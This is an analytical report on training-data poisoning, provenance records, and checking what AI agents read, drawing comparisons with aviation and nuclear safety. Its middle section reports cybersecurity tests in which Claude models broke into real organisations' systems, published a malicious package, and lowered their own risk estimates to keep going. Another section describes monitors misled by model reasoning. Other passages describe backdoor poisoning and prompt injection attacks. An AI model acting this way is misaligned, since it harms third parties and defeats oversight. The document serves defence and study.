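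Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. It can make the model worse in general, or it can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

A large training set may protect a model from poisoning less than developers once had reason to hope. If an attacker had to control even 0.1 percent of a huge data set, the attack would take an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of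 260 billion training tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

The largest models in use are much bigger than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also a fairly harmless result, but the researchers found the same pattern when the backdoor made a model switch languages and when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests. In each case, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

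Finding so few poisoned documents by reading a sample of the data would take a very long time. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents. A reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million of them, chosen at random, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 250. At one minute per document, that would take about 52,000 hours, or 26 years of full-time work, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the document as poisoned.

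Planted text must also survive the curators' processing. Graf and colleagues simulated this for pages where visitors can post comments. They found comments on 3.4 percent of web pages, and 71.9 percent of inserted comments survived when software extracted the text. Of those, 5.5 percent were on pages that passed Dolma 3's filters. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 percent of pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The estimate treats every page with comments as open to an attacker, although some sites review comments before publishing them.

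These figures may overstate the effect on a finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, and the models learned the preference. After ordinary training on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, but a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. The biased text made up at least 0.001 percent of tokens, about six times the share that created a backdoor in the largest models of Souly and colleagues.

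Screening the content helps but has limits. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, explains that a trigger can be an imperceptible pattern in an image or a writing style in text, so a reviewer may miss it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass automated screening and still make a small research model misaligned. Experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) showed that harmful examples can have a stronger effect when diluted with clean ones.

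### Known origin

A web crawler can record each page's address and when it collected the page. At 200 bytes per record, records for a billion pages take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. EASA's guidance can allow a record to start at the download, but such a record doesn't show whether someone planted text in the page before then.

A web address identifies the site that published a page but not who wrote each part of it. If a stranger posts a false claim under an article on a respected news site, the record will list the news site as the source. A curator who trusted sources by reputation would therefore trust the stranger's claim. Finding out who wrote each part of a page would take far more work than recording its address, and for anonymous text it is often impossible.

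Even basic records are often missing from data sets that developers share. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text data sets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, it found that more than 70 percent had no licence information and that licence error rates exceeded 50 percent. Audits like this can correct the record of who made a data set and how it may be used, but they do not test whether its contents are true.

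### Written quality requirements

Dolma 3's filters work like written requirements, because anyone can run them and get the same result. To pass the language filter, a document must score above 65 percent on a test for English and contain at least two common English words. Other filters limit repetition, check length and score writing quality.

These requirements measure the form of the text, so a well-written falsehood can pass. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with ordinary comments. The researchers did not consider the difference significant. The filters removed most pages of both kinds, mainly for reasons unrelated to planted text.

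People would have to check facts to enforce a requirement for factual accuracy. Checking 3,000 random documents could show whether the average error rate was acceptable, but it would almost never detect a problem confined to 250 documents among 260 million. Navigation data avoid this problem because each critical value has its own accuracy requirement.

### Recorded transformations

Web text goes through more drastic changes than a runway coordinate. Software strips out menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and discards most pages. If curators keep the program versions, settings and intermediate files, another team can repeat the process. The main drawback is storage, since four complete versions of a data set take roughly four times the space of one.

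Publishing the process can also help attackers. Graf and colleagues could test Dolma 3's filters because the tools are public, but an attacker can use the same tools to see what gets through. Keeping the tools private would hinder both attackers and independent auditors.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them, which makes provenance harder to record. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison, such as gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. A search for a claim's original wording may then find nothing even though the claim is still there. A useful record would have to link each new document to its source page and to a fixed copy of the model that rewrote it.

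### Integrity protection

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Hashes are most useful for image collections that consist of web addresses, because the image at an address can change after the curators have checked it. LAION-400M, for example, pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that an attacker could change the images at 0.01 percent of these addresses, or about 40,000 images, for roughly $60.

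If the curators published a 32-byte hash for each image, the list would take up about 13 gigabytes. Developers could then reject any image that had changed, but this would include images that a website had merely resized or compressed, so the usable collection would shrink over time. Storing the original images would avoid this, but it takes much more space and can raise copyright problems.

Like a checksum on navigation data, a hash cannot reveal an error that was already there when the curators calculated it.

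### Accredited suppliers

No regulator issues an equivalent of the FAA's letter for general-purpose training data. Common Crawl supplies copies of web pages and does not guarantee their accuracy. A developer could buy text only from publishers that accept audits and report errors, but a version of Dolma 3 without Common Crawl would lose 97 percent of its documents. The remaining text might be better, but a model trained on it would have much less to learn from.

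Supplier control is more practical in the later stages of training, when developers use smaller sets of examples to teach a model how to respond. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that anyone who can put text on the web may be able to reach the initial training data, while poisoning the later stages requires access to the developer's process. Developers usually know who writes the later examples and can audit those people or companies. They still need to do so because outside contractors often supply the examples, and Souly and colleagues found that a small number of bad ones can be enough to poison a model at this stage too.

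A buyer who needs data for a narrow use could also test it after delivery, as nuclear plants do in commercial-grade dedication, but nobody can list all the properties a buyer would have to verify in a web crawl. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recognises that combined data may have no owner in the usual sense, and suggests the system's owner may then have to take responsibility for it, as an airline does for its navigation database.

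### Independent test data

The club advises developers not to use the same items, or items from the same sources, in both training and validation data. This is difficult when the training set is a large part of the public web, because it may contain published test questions and their answers. Developers can search the training set for copies, but a search for matching words will miss rephrased questions.

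New private questions are safer but take a lot of expert time. If writing and checking each one takes half an hour, 3,000 questions take 1,500 hours. Developers also have to replace them after repeated use.

Even a fully independent test can miss a backdoor. A backdoored model could answer all 3,000 questions correctly because none of them contains the trigger. An attacker who knows the trigger can still use it, however rare it is in ordinary questions.

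### What standards and disclosure rules add

ISO/IEC 5259-3, an international standard on managing data quality for machine learning, was published in 2024 and became a European standard in May 2025. It covers data sets from specification and acquisition to decommissioning, and sets requirements for audits and documentation. It does not define detailed methods or metrics, so two developers could both meet the standard while setting very different limits for errors in their data.

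Japan AISI's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026), a voluntary guide from the country's AI safety institute, advises organisations to weigh quality against cost and accept that errors will occur, while taking particular care over provenance in high-risk uses. That is reasonable advice for a customer-service chatbot. Aviation rules apply the same principle by allowing a less accurate position for a large region of airspace than for a runway, but they also set a numerical accuracy requirement for each.

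Security agencies concentrate on tampering. In May 2025, agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly recommended that organisations track where their data come from, check them against hashes and use digital signatures for authorised changes. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* accompanies a voluntary code. Under the code, developers who train on public data should record where and when they obtained it, so that they can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected them.

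The European Union's AI Act goes further and, since August 2025, has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. On the official template, developers list the large public data sets they used and the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. This helps copyright holders see whether a developer may have used their work. It is much less useful against poisoning, because 250 poisoned documents could come from small sites outside the top 10 percent, and listing a domain does not show which of its pages were used.

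None of these measures combines the three features that make aviation's data chain effective: numerical requirements for individual values, outside approval of the supplier's process, and a duty to report errors within days. The British code comes closest to meeting an investigator's needs because it calls for records of individual sources, but it is voluntary.

### Whether records help when nobody can check the content

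Provenance is most valuable after someone discovers a problem. Suppose a website operator announces that an attacker controlled the site for a month. A developer with page-level records can list every document collected from the site that month and every model trained on them. If the site supplied 0.01 percent of 260 million documents, investigators would have to examine 26,000, which a small team could do. Without records, they would have to search the whole collection or treat every model as suspect.

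Records also make other defences possible. Some methods for detecting a poisoned model need a small set of clean data for comparison, and a developer can assemble one with more confidence from sources it knows and controls. Developers can also use records to find causes of misbehaviour that nobody thought to screen for. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have made models misaligned even with training data that were harmless or seemingly unrelated. If a model starts behaving strangely after an update, its developer can use the records to see which data were new, remove them in batches and retrain.

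The same limits underlie the argument that provenance gives false comfort. A record can be complete and accurate while the text it describes is false, and it may name a reputable website when the words came from an anonymous visitor. Poisoned pages that pass the filters get records as tidy as those of any other page. A developer that has spent heavily on documentation may present it as evidence that the model is safe, and a customer or regulator who cannot check the content may accept it.

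That criticism is right about using provenance to approve a model for a demanding task, because nobody can check most web text the way a surveyor can remeasure a runway. For the bolt-tightening assistant, a better safeguard would be to take the figure from the approved manual, where its origin and accuracy are known, and use the general-purpose model only to interpret the mechanic's question.

Despite this criticism, records are still useful for investigation and recall, and that use is easy to test. An auditor could pick 100 pages at random from the web archive and ask the developer which of its models had trained on them. A developer that needed months to answer, or had no answer, could not respond quickly to a real poisoning report, however detailed its published summary was.

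## Applying sensor verification to AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by browsing the web, opening files and running programs. Curators can filter web pages before a model trains on them, but an agent reads new pages as it works and may act on them within seconds. Those pages are the agent's equivalent of sensor readings, as are the files it opens, the results its tools return and the statements in its instructions about where it is and what it may do.

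Text is hard to treat as a measurement mainly because physics does not constrain it. The readings of flow meters at a pipe junction have to balance, but anyone can write a false statement that a supplier's bank details have changed as easily as a true one. Text can also carry commands, such as an instruction on a web page to ignore the user. A transmitter stuck at 15.5 MPa cannot make a computer ignore the other three channels.

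### Four incidents in which models discounted the evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

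The instructions, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, showed only what someone had intended. Nobody had checked them against the network the models actually had, and the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | How it described its situation | What ended the run or the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica | It recognised a real company and stopped |
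| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The systems belonged to the exercise | It used up its budget of text |

The Mythos 5 run was the most serious. The model reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, and soon decided to publish a malicious package in a public software repository. At one point it wrote in its reasoning that the repository looked real and that publishing there would be unacceptable, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. More than a thousand actions later, it published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's live database.

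Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared in July. The company's early view that the incidents were closer to operational failures relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In September it withdrew that view and identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it pursues a task even when this could cause harm.

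To measure the bias, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly judged only 1 percent that way in its reasoning. For the internal research model, which had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, the gap was smaller, at 66 percent for fresh copies and 31 percent during the run.

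A calculation shows how a starting assumption can survive so much contrary evidence. Suppose an agent begins 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent pieces should leave it 56 percent sure that the internet is real, and ten should leave it 91 percent sure. But if the agent assumes the simulation would reproduce every detail, each piece is equally likely either way and its estimate never changes. No reading can then produce a residual, much as an attacker can falsify two flow meters so that their readings still balance.

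Better evidence did not reliably change Mythos 5's behavior, either. At one decision point, Anthropic edited the record to make the internet look more real and ran the model again. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the test in about 45 percent of runs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload in 22 percent of runs.

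### Expiry, reminders and scope

An aircraft's flight computer can reject a reading that is too old. The internal research model's target was a machine that the test environment shut down automatically after 24 hours, but the machine's address had no expiry time attached. When the machine disappeared, the model searched for it and ended up attacking unrelated organisations. If the testers had attached an expiry time, the software running the model could have ended the task instead.

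Instructions can lose their effect as they age, even while they are still valid. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the latest item in its context, 55 percent when it had taken one turn since, and 40 percent after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Repeating the limits before each risky action should therefore help, though not every time.

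The original instructions did not list which systems were in scope. This mattered most for Opus 4.7, which correctly recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. In replays, a record showing that the business was years old hardly changed the model's behaviour. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of runs that touched it from about 69 to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator cut the share to zero.

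A more dependable remedy is to have a conventional program enforce a list of permitted addresses. Like a range check on an aircraft's position, this check gives the same result whatever the model has inferred about its situation.

### Checking the evidence separately

The fresh copies of Mythos 5 suggest an inexpensive second channel, in which another copy judges each piece of evidence without seeing the earlier work on the task. The two copies share weights, so they are independent only in context, but context caused much of the trouble here. The method's value also depends on how often a fresh copy would mistake simulated output for real output.

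Anthropic found that context can mislead a monitor too. One of its language-model monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat the actions as having no real stakes. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A virtual sensor has the same weakness when its inputs include the reading it is supposed to check.

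Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written down the harm it was causing; its actions and their results did not raise an alarm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both cases, but it would require more computing and probably produce more false alarms.

For facts about the outside world, a second source needs a separate origin. Three news sites that reprint one agency's story count as a single channel. If an agent receives an email with new bank details for a supplier, calling the phone number in that email doesn't verify them, because anyone who forged the details could also have supplied the number. Calling a number from last year's contract provides an independent check.

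### What to do when sources disagree

When Anthropic interrupted one replay to ask Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, the answer was 5 percent. Suppose attacking a real company does 100 times as much damage as abandoning a simulated exercise. The expected damage is then 0.05 × 100 = 5 from continuing and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from stopping. Stopping is better whenever the probability that the target is real is above about 1 percent.

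When asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 percent, or less. In similar exchanges, it withdrew its earlier admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or reduced its actions 7 percent of the time. A safe default should not depend on the agent's own estimate, because the agent can revise it until it permits the action.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Current models do not consistently do this. In a simulated version of the incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The newer models took this action only after stating that the situation was simulated.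 Because they were right, it is hard to predict what they would do in a real incident.

Deliberate connections can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

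A safe default also needs a working way to stop, just as an aircraft's runtime monitor needs a working fallback. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after accidentally making the target unreachable, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a way to quit without penalty, the model quit in every replay that began when the target disappeared. It quit in only 40 percent of replays that began later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real.

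### Commands hidden in data

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening model to approve it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), he compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

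Filters that look for suspicious text can fail once an attacker adapts. In *AutoDojo* (2026), one filter blocked every attack from a fixed set, but 28 percent succeeded after a model rewrote them using a few trial queries.

Researchers have had more success by training the agent against attackers that keep changing. *CoER* (2026) reports that this cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3 to 0.2 percent and raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 39.6 to 76.2 percent. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar method reduced the attack success rate by 88.5 percent. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained models to judge whether an embedded instruction is relevant to the user's task. They report that six adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 2.92 percent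 of the time on one model and 3.75 percent on another.

Commercial models have improved as well. The Decoder reports that no attack on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and typical, the true success rate would be below about 2.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. That rate is low for one user, but an attacker can plant the same text where thousands of agents will read it.

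Other defences limit what the agent can do after it has read a malicious instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which runs outside the model and controls the agent's use of tools. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, no better than the standard attack's 4.2 percent. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 47.5 to 20.8 percent in a messaging application and from 56.3 to 28.5 percent in an office application, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers tried only one adaptive attack, which they wrote by hand.

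David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection and recommends designing systems to limit the damage. He endorses a rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no access to the payment system. Nuclear plants use isolating devices for a similar reason.

### Cryptographic and physical anchors

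Content Credentials, a format from the industry group C2PA, attach a digitally signed record to images, videos and documents. The record contains a hash of the file and can list the camera or program that made it and any later edits. Software can drop the record without a trace when it copies a file, so a missing record proves little. A valid record doesn't prove that the content is true, since a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a forged letter.

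Signatures are more useful for deciding who may give an agent orders. A conventional program could accept payment instructions only if they carry the user's signature, and reject any from a web page. The program has to enforce this outside the model, because a model that reads signed and unsigned text together may still follow instructions from either.

According to Anthropic, the internal research model found that the security certificates it received came from a genuine authority. This cryptographic evidence would have been very hard for a simulator to fake without a stolen private key, so it deserved more weight than most of the other clues. The model still concluded that it was in a replica, and it reached the same conclusion in 75 percent of replays.

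The model took a reply that arrived in 0.155 seconds as one sign of a simulation because it considered the reply too fast. The measurement was real evidence, since physics limits reply times. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within one millisecond cannot come from a server more than 100 km away. But in 0.155 seconds a signal can travel 31,000 km, enough for a round trip to most places on Earth if there are no other delays, so the model set the wrong limit.

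Agents can judge a claim more reliably when they can test it directly. A coding agent can run a program to check that it works instead of trusting a comment, and an agent that controls a pump can compare the reported flow with the change in a tank's level. Agents can't test most claims on web pages this way.

### Whether models can vote like sensors

Developers sometimes ask several models to check the same action. If each of three checkers misses 5 percent of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, all three miss 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If a tenth of each checker's misses come from a cause that affects all three, the probability is

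0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051,

or about 1 in 196. Common-cause failure makes the system about 40 times worse, and no number of extra checkers with the same shared weakness can reduce the rate below 1 in 200.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a vote among the programs determines the output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently. They ran each program on a million test cases. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs even though they worked separately.

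Language models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the best model from each of three companies may therefore provide less independence than it seems to.

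A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5 percent right. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right.

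Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.827, or between 0.60 and 0.69 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. If the errors of 15 models were independent, averaging should shrink them by a factor of √15, or 3.87. In two comparisons, averaging shrank them by factors of only 1.00 and 1.04.

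*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes shared errors with a simple formula:

Z = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ,

where U is a random factor common to all the models, ξ is a random factor particular to one model, and ρ is the correlation between any two. A model makes an error when its Z falls below a threshold. With thresholds set so that each of three checkers misses 5 percent, and with ρ at 0.6, all three miss about 1 case in 130. The measured correlations above concern other kinds of error, so 0.6 is only an illustration.

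Choosing models for their diversity may help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models in diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than models in other groups of similar ability, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Adding a check that works in a different way can reduce missed dangerous actions more than adding another model, even if the check is less accurate than the model. Suppose a conventional program that compares payments with a list of known accounts misses 20 percent of dangerous actions, for reasons unrelated to the models' mistakes. About 0.7 percent of dangerous actions would be missed by both of two models described earlier. Adding the program would reduce this to about 0.14 percent, while adding a third model would reduce it only to about 0.51 percent.
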